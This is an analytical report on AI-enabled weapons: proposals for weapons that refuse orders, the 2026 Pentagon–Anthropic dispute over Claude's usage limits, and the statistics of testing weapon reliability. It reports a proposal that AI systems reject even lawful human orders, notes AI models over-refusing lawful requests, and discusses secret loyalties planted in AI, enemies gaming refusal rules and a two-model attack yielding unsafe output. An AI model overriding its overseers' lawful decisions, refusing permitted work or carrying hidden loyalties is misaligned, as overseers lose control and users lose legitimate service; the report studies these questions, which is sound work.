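Grimal and Pollard want future machines to question human decisions much more broadly. Under their "robot rules of engagement", an AI would continually check the target and the proportionality of the attack. It would also look for signs that the order came from a human flaw such as revenge or self-preservation. If it found human error, it should reject even a lawful order. Several independent systems would each make one of these checks. Grimal and Pollard test the idea on the most extreme order, a nuclear launch, and argue that commanders will eventually have to use such systems and respect their refusals.

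A hypothetical example shows how accurate the checks would have to be. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is unlawful and that any of five independent checks can veto an order. Each check catches half of the unlawful orders and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the lawful ones. Together they catch 97 per cent of the unlawful orders, but they also reject about 96 lawful orders in every 1,000 orders given. Ninety-nine per cent of refusals would be mistakes, and officers would soon treat a refusal as a fault to work around. For two-thirds of refusals to be right, each check could wrongly reject only about one lawful order in 10,000.

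It would be easier for a weapon to judge orders accurately if it could refuse only manifestly unlawful ones, because these differ most from ordinary orders. Grimal and Pollard propose that it also check lawful orders for motives of revenge or self-preservation, which would give it many more chances to make mistakes. They assume that future machines will be capable enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious", so their proposal is a poor guide to what an army should install today.

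They compare their system to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which lowers the nose when a pilot has raised it too far. Such a system can also override a human who is right, a danger they acknowledge in a footnote. In 2019 airlines had to ground the Boeing 737 Max after its anti-stall system malfunctioned.

### Refusing to serve a coup

The argument for refusal is different when the person giving the orders is trying to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so would no longer need to win over the people whose reluctance has made coups difficult.

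Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of 100 officers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is about 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of one program replace them, all deciding alike, and the program has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of full cooperation is 95 per cent. Real officers influence one another, and some coups succeed, so 0.6 per cent understates the plot's chances. But replacing many people with one program removes a check even if the program is no more obedient than the average officer.

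Forethought recommends that developers forbid their AI systems to assist coups, in the documents that describe how a model should behave and in government contracts. It also recommends that the systems follow the law, and that those that help build other AI refuse to insert secret loyalties. A weapon with a secret loyalty has a hidden limit, because it obeys some people and refuses others. An army that lets its weapons refuse orders therefore has to know who set the conditions for refusal.

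A rule against coups also requires the machine to recognise a coup. After a disputed election, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and a drone's camera footage cannot show which side is right. An AI system that drafts plans for a headquarters has more of the relevant information. A mechanical rule might work better for the drone, such as a lock that prevents armed use inside its own country unless two separate institutions release the lock.

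Anthropic has published a "constitution" that describes how its Claude models should behave. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the military, where such a refusal would matter most. Those models may still have trained limits, but a citizen or a soldier cannot learn what they are from the published document.

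### How a veto can go wrong

A machine may misjudge the context that makes an attack lawful or unlawful. A soldier walking towards a position with his hands raised may be surrendering, and a man lying still may be wounded or aiming a rifle. People misread such scenes too, but they can use what happened a minute earlier or what a prisoner said that morning. If software lacks that information, its veto will stop some lawful attacks and fail to stop some unlawful ones.

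An enemy can also stage the conditions for a refusal. If a munition never fires near a vehicle marked with a red cross, an enemy can paint red crosses on trucks and park one beside each launcher. The law of war forbids this, but the trick may still protect the launchers. Human crews can be fooled the same way, but they can adapt the same day. A fleet of identical weapons would keep refusing until someone changed the rule, and loosening it would endanger real ambulances.

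The most practical objection to letting a weapon refuse orders is that commanders may stop using it or disable its veto, as submarine captains disabled the Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder. Those captains were responding to a defect, not a refusal, but a battery commander whose gun once refused to fire at an incoming missile would have as much reason to distrust the gun.

This objection is weaker for planned strikes. If a weapon refuses to attack a bridge at noon, a commander can often review the target and attack at two o'clock. The objection is strongest for air defence, where a wrong refusal may get the crew killed within a minute.

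### When to refuse, and whom to ask

Designers can reduce these problems by restricting when a weapon may refuse or by letting a person decide. Suppose a munition is in the air on its way to destroy a rocket launcher when an ambulance stops beside the launcher.

A weapon that can refuse only before launch checks its orders, area and ammunition, and refuses to launch if something is wrong. The commander then has time to correct the order or use another weapon. After launch the weapon carries out the order, so it would strike a launcher even if an ambulance were beside it. This design suits a missile that flies for two minutes better than a munition that circles for two hours.

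The army could instead state the weapon's limits in advance. For example, it might write in the manual that the munition turns away if it detects an ambulance within 100 metres of the target. Commanders can then plan for a refusal as they do for a missile whose sensor doesn't work in fog. The Pentagon's directive already requires such limits on time and area. But every operator has to learn the rule, and the more people know it, the sooner the enemy will learn it.

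In a third design, the munition pauses and requests a human decision. This uses human judgement where it is most valuable, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a military system may have no communications or may act faster than a commander can intervene. The weapon therefore needs a default action if it receives no answer. Suppose munitions pause 100 times, ten of the proposed attacks are wrong, and jamming blocks 40 of the requests at random. If people answer the other 60 correctly, munitions that fire by default will make about four wrong attacks, while those that hold fire will make none but will fail to attack about 36 legitimate targets.

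The last design gives the veto to a second person, such as a legal officer at headquarters. The weapon flags the ambulance, and the attack goes ahead only if both the commander and the legal officer agree. The weapon never overrules anyone, and a commander who wants to make an unlawful attack needs an accomplice. This takes time and a working communications link, and it helps little if the second person sees only the same information that misled the commander. To protect against a coup, the second person would also have to be someone the commander cannot dismiss.

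A force can combine these designs. For example, a munition might check its orders before launch, request confirmation when it can, and turn away if it gets no reply. The force would print this default in the manual. An air-defence gun could have a different default, because the ship may be lost if the gun holds fire.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

All of these designs leave open who chooses the limits. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, clashed over this question with Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, always under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but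 kept those two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for different reasons. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where the law had not yet caught up with it. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the necessary safeguards did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted. He described the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine as vital.

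The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in the forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The dispute was therefore less about whether the military planned such uses that year than about who could rule them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a "veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

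On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

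The official case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". One reason was that, by his account, Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two restrictions. Another was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

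A commander would be right to worry about a weapon that needed a company's permission by telephone during an attack. But the call would have been to request an exception for a use the contract barred, so the department could have avoided it by using another product for that purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department change suppliers.

### A contract, a trained limit and the next version

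Michael's memorandum treated several ways of restricting a model as one danger. Readers can distinguish them using the evidence in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Restriction | Could it stop Claude during an operation? | What the military can do |
|---|---|---|
| A contract term barring a use | No, because Anthropic cannot enforce it technically | Renegotiate or choose another supplier |
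| A limit trained into the model | Yes, if the model refuses a request | Test that version on the intended tasks |
| The supplier's power to change the model | Not in a version already deployed | Keep the tested version until a new one passes |

The contract term is enforced by legal means, but Anthropic cannot see the military's requests and might not learn of a breach. The term could still matter to a commander, because a force that obeys its contracts would not use the model for the barred purpose. However, the force would know about this restriction before the battle.

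Limits trained into a model can cause it to refuse a request during use, even when the contract permits that request. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem. The high refusal rates of several companies' models in the veterans' test also suggest that a supplier may accept "all lawful uses" and still deliver a model that refuses lawful requests.

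Commercial Claude also has separate safeguards that can intervene during use. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores requests for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. It can only train a replacement, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. This largely removes the concern that a model could be shut down in the middle of an operation. But the military still depends on its supplier, because enemies will adapt and an old model will fall behind. The department would then have to accept whatever limits the next version had, or do without it.

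### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court for each. The older law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

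Lin noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials had also kept negotiating, and on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling left the department free to choose a different supplier.

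The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Challenges to it go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, where a panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also reasoned that the dispute over the foreign operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

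The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. It focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority responded to the point that Anthropic had no remote off switch by saying that the company shapes each new version and that the military cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

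Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. She read "manipulate" together with nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. Any company that replaced Anthropic would then have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

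The two courts agreed more than their results suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the older law, but the courts disagreed about free speech. The majority saw no link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, because the department had tolerated the advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed, as an extract in Reason shows. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The timing supports the majority's view that the contract set off the dispute, but it does not explain why the government did more than end the contract. Hegseth had at first forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no legal basis.

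The majority's argument is also stronger for limits trained into Claude than for contract terms that Anthropic cannot enforce through the software. A trained limit does deny a function, and the department had reason to want to know about it, but such a contract term does not change how Claude operates. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* states the government's case more broadly, arguing that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter, or attach conditions to technology can create an operational risk without any intent to sabotage. That is true, but it applies to almost every supplier of complex equipment.

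On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

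### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also tried to write its preference for few refusals into a contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates", and lists their testing and refinement among OpenAI's deliverables.

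The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for but weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted, because it is not established that OpenAI signed this text. It is labelled version P00003, and a separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to a version with that number. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that this was the signed one. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and later said that it was not the final version. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the department removed it. The department says that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. Neither had given The Intercept the final text, and a later agreement, signed on 27 February, has the same heading with everything beneath it blacked out.

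Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also describe a model that answers nearly all lawful military requests and refuses the rare unlawful one, since its overall refusal rate would also be very low. To separate these cases, a better clause would set a maximum rate for refusing lawful requests and a minimum rate for refusing manifestly unlawful ones, and name who decides which requests belong in each category.

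### Who should write the limits

A supplier can judge well what its model cannot do reliably, because it has seen the model fail in training and testing. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability, and better models could eventually remove it. Whether the state may watch its citizens or use force without a human decision is a political question, and a company has no more authority to settle it than any other contractor. A company may still decline to sell its model for these uses, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it may now lose its other military business if it does.

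Letting the military set every limit has a different weakness, because the officials who want to use a weapon would also decide what it may refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes the outside checks as weak. Contracts often require companies to keep no data about government use, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to supervise it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI less likely to affect the whole force.

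Congress could write the most important limits into law, so that they apply to every supplier and remain in force after a change of contractor or defence secretary. Engineers would still have to build a model that refuses an order to fire on prisoners, and someone would have to show that this limit works without also stopping lawful attacks on which a crew's lives depend.

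## What testing can and cannot prove about a weapon's behaviour

Engineers have to show that a weapon's limits work, whoever sets them, and that the weapon still attacks the targets it should. Their test results also give a commander a kind of control. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to overrule a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. Once a munition has flown out of radio range, its commander has only indirect control, and much of that comes from tests that other people ran months or years earlier.

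Testing includes verification, which checks that a weapon meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification fits the weapon's purpose. The Patriot software that misclassified a British Tornado could have passed verification because it followed its rules. The failure was in validation, because those rules were too broad for Iraq.

### From code checks to soldiers in the field

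Suppose an army is developing a munition that circles over an area and attacks rocket launchers. Engineers first check the code for mistakes, such as a search area that one program sends in miles and another reads as kilometres. Automated checks can run every night. A simulated flight across the International Date Line might have caught the fault that shut down the F-22s' computers. But the munition's image classifier learned from examples, so no line of code describes a launcher, and nobody can tell by reading the code whether the classifier confuses launchers with buses. Testers have to show it pictures it did not learn from and count its mistakes.

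Engineers then run the software through thousands of simulated missions, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage. This can reveal bad decisions that the software makes only when several things happen at once, such as losing its link just as a second launcher appears. But the simulation contains only what its builders put in. If they depict smoke as a grey haze, while real smoke is hot and glows in the munition's infrared camera, the munition may pass every simulated run and fail the first time it encounters real smoke.

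Next, engineers connect the real camera and computer to the simulator, which feeds them artificial scenes. This reveals faults in the equipment and its timing. A classifier that takes a hundredth of a second on an office computer may take a fifth of a second on the munition's small processor, so the munition aims behind a moving launcher. Engineers may also have to compress an AI model to fit the processor, which can change the model's outputs.

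Firing a weapon on a range tests what a simulator leaves out, including the engine, fuze and warhead. But range firing can still miss a fault if it differs from combat in a way that hides the fault, as the US Navy's practice shots missed two faults in the Mark 14 torpedo.

In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use a weapon against a mock enemy. They may set the wrong search area or trust a display they should question, mistakes that the engineers who built the weapon rarely make. Such tests exposed Patriot's misclassifications before the 2003 war, but a test helps only if the developers correct the faults it reveals.

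The later stages are more realistic but allow far fewer trials. A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) therefore recommends combining live testing with "virtual" testing, in which real people operate simulated equipment, and "constructive" testing, in which computers simulate the people too. For example, a real munition could fly over an empty range while its computer receives signals from simulated buses and launchers. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also wants the Pentagon to test in repeated rounds and use "digital twins", virtual copies that engineers update with data from the real weapon.

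### How many trials are enough

A weapon that has worked in every trial may still fail in the next, so the value of a clean record depends on its length. Let R be the chance that the weapon succeeds in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. Testers who want to show a success rate of at least R, with confidence C, need enough trials that a weapon with exactly that rate would get through them all with a probability of only 1 − C:

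Rⁿ = 1 − C

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials, which testers round up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon's success rate is at least 99 per cent, testers need 299 trials without a failure. This is the natural logarithm of 0.05 (−2.996) divided by that of 0.99 (−0.01005), which gives about 298.1, rounded up.

| Success rate to show | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence |
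|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.9999% (one failure in a million) | about 3 million |

When the maximum acceptable failure rate is low, the number of trials a weapon must complete without failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets that rate is about three divided by the rate. A weapon that fails more often than the maximum would pass this test less than one time in 20.

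If the weapon fails once, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim. Even a weapon that meets the requirement can easily fail the 299-trial test. One that succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing all 299 trials without a failure.

Few armies could fire that many missiles in tests. At an assumed price of $1 million each, 299 shots would cost $299 million and 2,995 would cost about $3 billion, excluding targets and crews. In the United States, the Pentagon's test office must approve how many test articles a programme buys for live-fire tests, which examine how well systems survive attack and how much damage weapons do, according to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*.

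A few successful shots prove little about a weapon's reliability. Even if both of the Mark 14 torpedo's live shots before approval had succeeded, they would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it worked at least 22 per cent of the time. Twenty shots without a failure would raise that minimum to 86 per cent. By the Army's count, Patriot succeeded against nine out of nine Iraqi missiles in 2003, which supports a success rate of at least 72 per cent.

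These figures also treat all trials as alike. If light, weather, terrain, range and jamming all matter, and each has three levels, there are 243 combinations. Showing 99 per cent reliability in every combination would take 72,657 shots. With carefully chosen combinations, testers can cover every pair of levels from different conditions in as few as 11 shots. Testing this way finds failures that depend on one or two conditions, but it can miss one that occurs only when dusk, dust and jamming are all present.

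Choosing a target is cheaper to test than hitting it, because testers can fly the munition unarmed or replay recorded sensor data. At a tenth of a second per decision, a computer could make three million decisions in about three and a half days. If it made no errors, the test would support a failure rate no higher than one in a million for scenes like those in the recordings, provided that someone had correctly labelled what each scene contained.

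An error rate of one in a million may still be too high for commanders to trust a weapon, because a system that monitors the sky all day has a great many chances to make an error. Patriot's wrong shots in 2003 amounted to about one for every million friendly aircraft its units could have observed, and commanders still barred it from firing without permission.

### Why a fuze can meet a one-in-a-million standard

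The American design standard for fuzes, *MIL-STD-1316E*, allows no more than one fuze in a million to arm or go off before the intended arming sequence begins. Confirming that rate by firing alone would take about three million shells, and nobody fires that many to certify a fuze. Once the sequence begins, the limits on arming are looser, at one in 10,000 before the shell leaves the barrel and one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a presentation by a US Army fuze engineer, gives the same figures and dates the latest revision of the standard to 2017. Engineers must calculate the rate, then verify it by test and analysis "to the extent practical".

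Engineers calculate the probability of a fuze accident with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the accident back to the faults that could cause it. If either of two faults could cause the accident, their probabilities roughly add. If it takes both, the probabilities multiply, as long as the faults are independent. Two independent locks therefore need a failure rate of only one in 1,000 each to bring the chance of both failing down to one in a million. Testers can check the rate for each lock with 2,995 clean trials, so about 6,000 trials of the locks can replace three million trials of the whole fuze.

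The evidence that the locks are independent comes mostly from physics and design. Each lock responds to a different effect of firing and is simple enough for engineers to list the ways it can fail. Engineers also look for single causes that could defeat both locks. Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, gives the example of heat disabling two components at once, and describes a planned requirement for lock designs that minimise such failures.

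According to Redington, the Army's fuze safety board has engineers assume, when they calculate a fuze's failure rate, that software and microprocessor logic fail about 100 per cent of the time. The fuze's other parts must then achieve the required rate of one in a million. This assumption is harsh, but it means engineers don't have to estimate a failure rate for the software and logic that they could not defend.

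The result can still be wrong, because it depends on probabilities that engineers assume. Redington recalls certified components that failed after someone had marked them "pass". The one-in-a-million figure covers only unwanted arming and detonation, not duds or shells aimed at the wrong target.

### Why separate programs can fail together

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked whether testing could show that software meets the standards for systems such as aircraft controls. The strictest standards allow a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running one copy of the software would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait about 114 years.

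Correcting faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. In one program that the two NASA researchers analysed, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. But each remaining fault caused failures less often, and so took longer to find. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

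Another approach, modelled on the fuze, is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. Suppose each version is wrong on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, two versions are wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion, and a system that runs once a second has roughly a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the errors are not independent, the chance could be as high as one in 100.

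To test the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than the assumption predicts. Teams working separately can still make the same mistake, perhaps because they find the same part of the problem hard.

Two classifiers trained on the same pictures could fail together. Suppose a munition attacks only when two classifiers agree that an object is a launcher, and that each mistakes something else for a launcher in one scene out of 1,000. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in one scene out of a million. But suppose the training pictures included no buses with ladders on the roof, and half of each classifier's errors come from scenes where such a bus fools both. Both are then wrong in about 500 scenes out of a million. Even if they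 shared only 1 per cent of their errors, both would be wrong in about 11 scenes out of a million.

The second classifier still helps, since it halves the number of wrong attacks in the worse case. But the army cannot certify a combined error rate by multiplying the two separate rates. It would have to measure how often both classifiers are wrong together, which would again require three million trials. Training them on different pictures, or giving one of them radar instead of a camera, should reduce these shared errors, but only a test can show by how much.

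Butler and Finelli's evidence concerns programs that people wrote, so it supports this point only indirectly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites more relevant evidence from research on vision and language systems. In that research, nominally independent decisions tended to be similar when the systems shared an underlying model.

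Testing can still provide useful evidence about software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Those levels may be enough for some weapons. An army can reasonably hope to show that a munition picks the right target 99 times in 100 under the conditions of the test. It is harder to show that the error rate is much lower than that, or that the result holds when conditions change.

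### From the range to the battlefield

Software faults are present from the start and do not come from wear. Software fails when it receives an input that triggers one of these faults, so a failure rate depends on both the software and the inputs it received.

Suppose the munition chooses wrongly once in 1,000 decisions in clear air and once in 10 in smoke. On a test range where 1 per cent of scenes contain smoke, it is wrong about twice in 1,000 decisions and has a better than even chance of completing 299 trials without an error. In a battle where half the scenes contain smoke, the same munition is wrong about once in 20 decisions. Patriot batteries faced a similar shift in conditions in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

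An enemy can make a weapon fail more often than it did in testing by choosing the inputs it receives. If one camouflage pattern in 1,000 hides a launcher from the munition, even a well-designed test of 299 trials with random patterns has only a 26 per cent chance of including a pattern that hides the launcher. An enemy who discovers such a pattern will paint it on every launcher, and the munition's failure rate will rise from one in 1,000 to nearly 100 per cent.

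A software update raises a different problem, because earlier trials tested only the old version. The new one may behave quite differently, as Claude's refusal rates did from one version to the next. Testers can rerun old tests automatically after each update to find damage to things they already knew to check, but they cannot fire another 299 missiles every month. The Pentagon's test office keeps a programme under its oversight if the programme plans substantial changes to the system's capabilities or if the threat changes, according to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*.

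Weapons that pass their tests individually can also fail when used together. For example, if two munitions are each designed to attack the hottest vehicle in an area, the first may hit a launcher and set fire to a lorry beside it, causing the second to attack the lorry. An army with ten types of autonomous weapon has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to test, not counting combinations with allied or enemy weapons.

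### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues examine these gaps for AI agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. Their analysis, published in August 2026, draws on 240 testing practices from 26 mostly official documents and about a dozen interviews. They divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, evidence and an argument that connects the two. For the munition, the claim might be that it rarely attacks buses, the evidence might be 299 clean flights, and the argument would be that combat resembles those flights closely enough. They find that the argument is the weak part for AI agents.

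They identify eight assumptions behind ordinary testing, and agents weaken all of them. The last column of the table lists the narrower claims that testers might still be able to support.

| What ordinary tests assume | How an AI agent weakens it | What testers might still show |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | It invents plans with many steps | It keeps to a defined role, and certain actions stay blocked |
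| Testers know the inputs beforehand | It chooses which sources to consult | Where each input came from |
| The connected systems stay the same | It gains tools or helper agents after approval | How it performs with the approved connections |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Small early differences change every later step | How much its behaviour normally varies between runs |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | Its stored memories change its behaviour | Whether it still behaves as it did when tested |
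| The goal stays fixed | It reorders its own priorities | That its priorities moved, though not always whether they should have |
| Parts behave together as they did alone | Agents act on one another's free-form messages | How one particular combination behaves |
| A person can supervise it | It works too fast or is too hard to follow | Not assessed |

One of their scenarios shows how sampling can go wrong. Testers normally group similar cases and try one from each group. In this scenario, an agent proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that would move between support areas, and the other is screening the main attack, which begins in an hour. A tester who groups both as "unit reassignments" and checks only the first would approve an agent that leaves the attack exposed.

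The methods behind the narrower claims in the table are often new, and nobody has validated them in military command. Supervision is the most serious omission, because armed forces promise human oversight as well as testing. Richard and colleagues left it out because assessing it requires experiments on people and a stable measure of the system's performance.

Their analysis rests largely on inference from how agents work and how testers describe their methods. It includes no trials, and classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. One experiment they cite supports the worry about combinations. An attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by using two AI models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either model alone.

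The findings apply less to a munition with a fixed classifier and no memory. Its software, goal and connections stay the same between test and launch, so several of the assumptions hold reasonably well. The findings would apply strongly to an agent that decides where to send the munition.

### The Pentagon's manual for testing AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out how the American military should carry out operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its main safeguard against flattering results is a set of test data that developers never see. This set must not overlap with the data developers use to train and adjust a model, or with the data they share with testers. It must also include unfamiliar examples, so that a model cannot pass by memorising the answers.

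The manual requires test strategies to cover precision and recall as well as accuracy, which helps to expose both failures to fire and unintended engagements. Recall is the share of hostile contacts that a weapon attacks, and precision is the share of its attacks that are correct. A weapon that attacks 47 of 50 hostile contacts and 63 of 950 non-hostile contacts has an accuracy of 93 per cent and a recall of 94 per cent, but a precision of only 43 per cent.

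Testers must also assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. This comes close to testing predictability itself. For example, testers might pause a simulation and ask operators what the munition will do next.

The manual sets no general success rate, so each programme defines its own. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the manual without changes in July 2026. A month earlier, the department had launched its Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and offer commanders options, and had promised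 "rigorous testing". General test rules still apply to such agents, but the AI manual does not cover the generative models that most agents run on.

### Narrower claims and continuing checks

An army that cannot prove a weapon safe everywhere can restrict where it is used. A ban on using the munition in smoke would cut its error rate in the half-smoky battle from one in 20 to one in 1,000. Makers of self-driving cars define the roads, speeds and weather for which they have tested a car. Richard and colleagues suggest doing the same for weapons, but point out that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance and contains an opponent. The smoke ban would also rule out half of the munition's possible engagements. Because smoke may arrive after launch, the munition would need a way to detect it and turn back.

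Engineers can enforce some restrictions with a run-time monitor, a separate and simpler program that checks each proposed action before the weapon carries it out. A monitor that compares the munition's position with its authorised area does not need to recognise launchers, so it can stop an attack outside the area even when the classifier is wrong. Such a monitor resembles a fuze's two locks more closely than a second classifier would, because position and picture come from different sensors. But it cannot prevent an attack on a bus inside the area, and an enemy who fakes the satellite signal could make it block an attack inside the area or allow one outside it.

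For a program as small as that monitor, engineers may be able to replace sampling with formal proof, which shows mathematically that the program obeys a stated rule for every possible input. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. The engineers also need a rule they can write precisely, such as "Never release the warhead outside these coordinates." A rule against attacking buses would not qualify, because nobody has an exact definition of a bus in terms of the pixels in a picture. A proof about the software also does not cover a broken sensor or a badly chosen rule. Engineers could have proved that Patriot's software followed its missile criteria even though those criteria were too broad.

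Testers can also look for failures deliberately. The Pentagon's manual requires live-fire tests to include attempts to deceive a model, corrupt its data and extract information from it. In the camouflage example, a team that studies the classifier and adjusts its patterns after each attempt has a far better chance of finding the one in 1,000 than a team that picks patterns at random. But if the team finds nothing, the formula for clean trials does not apply, because the team's attempts were not a random sample of what an enemy would try. The result depends on the team's skill and time, and an enemy with more of either may find a failure the team missed.

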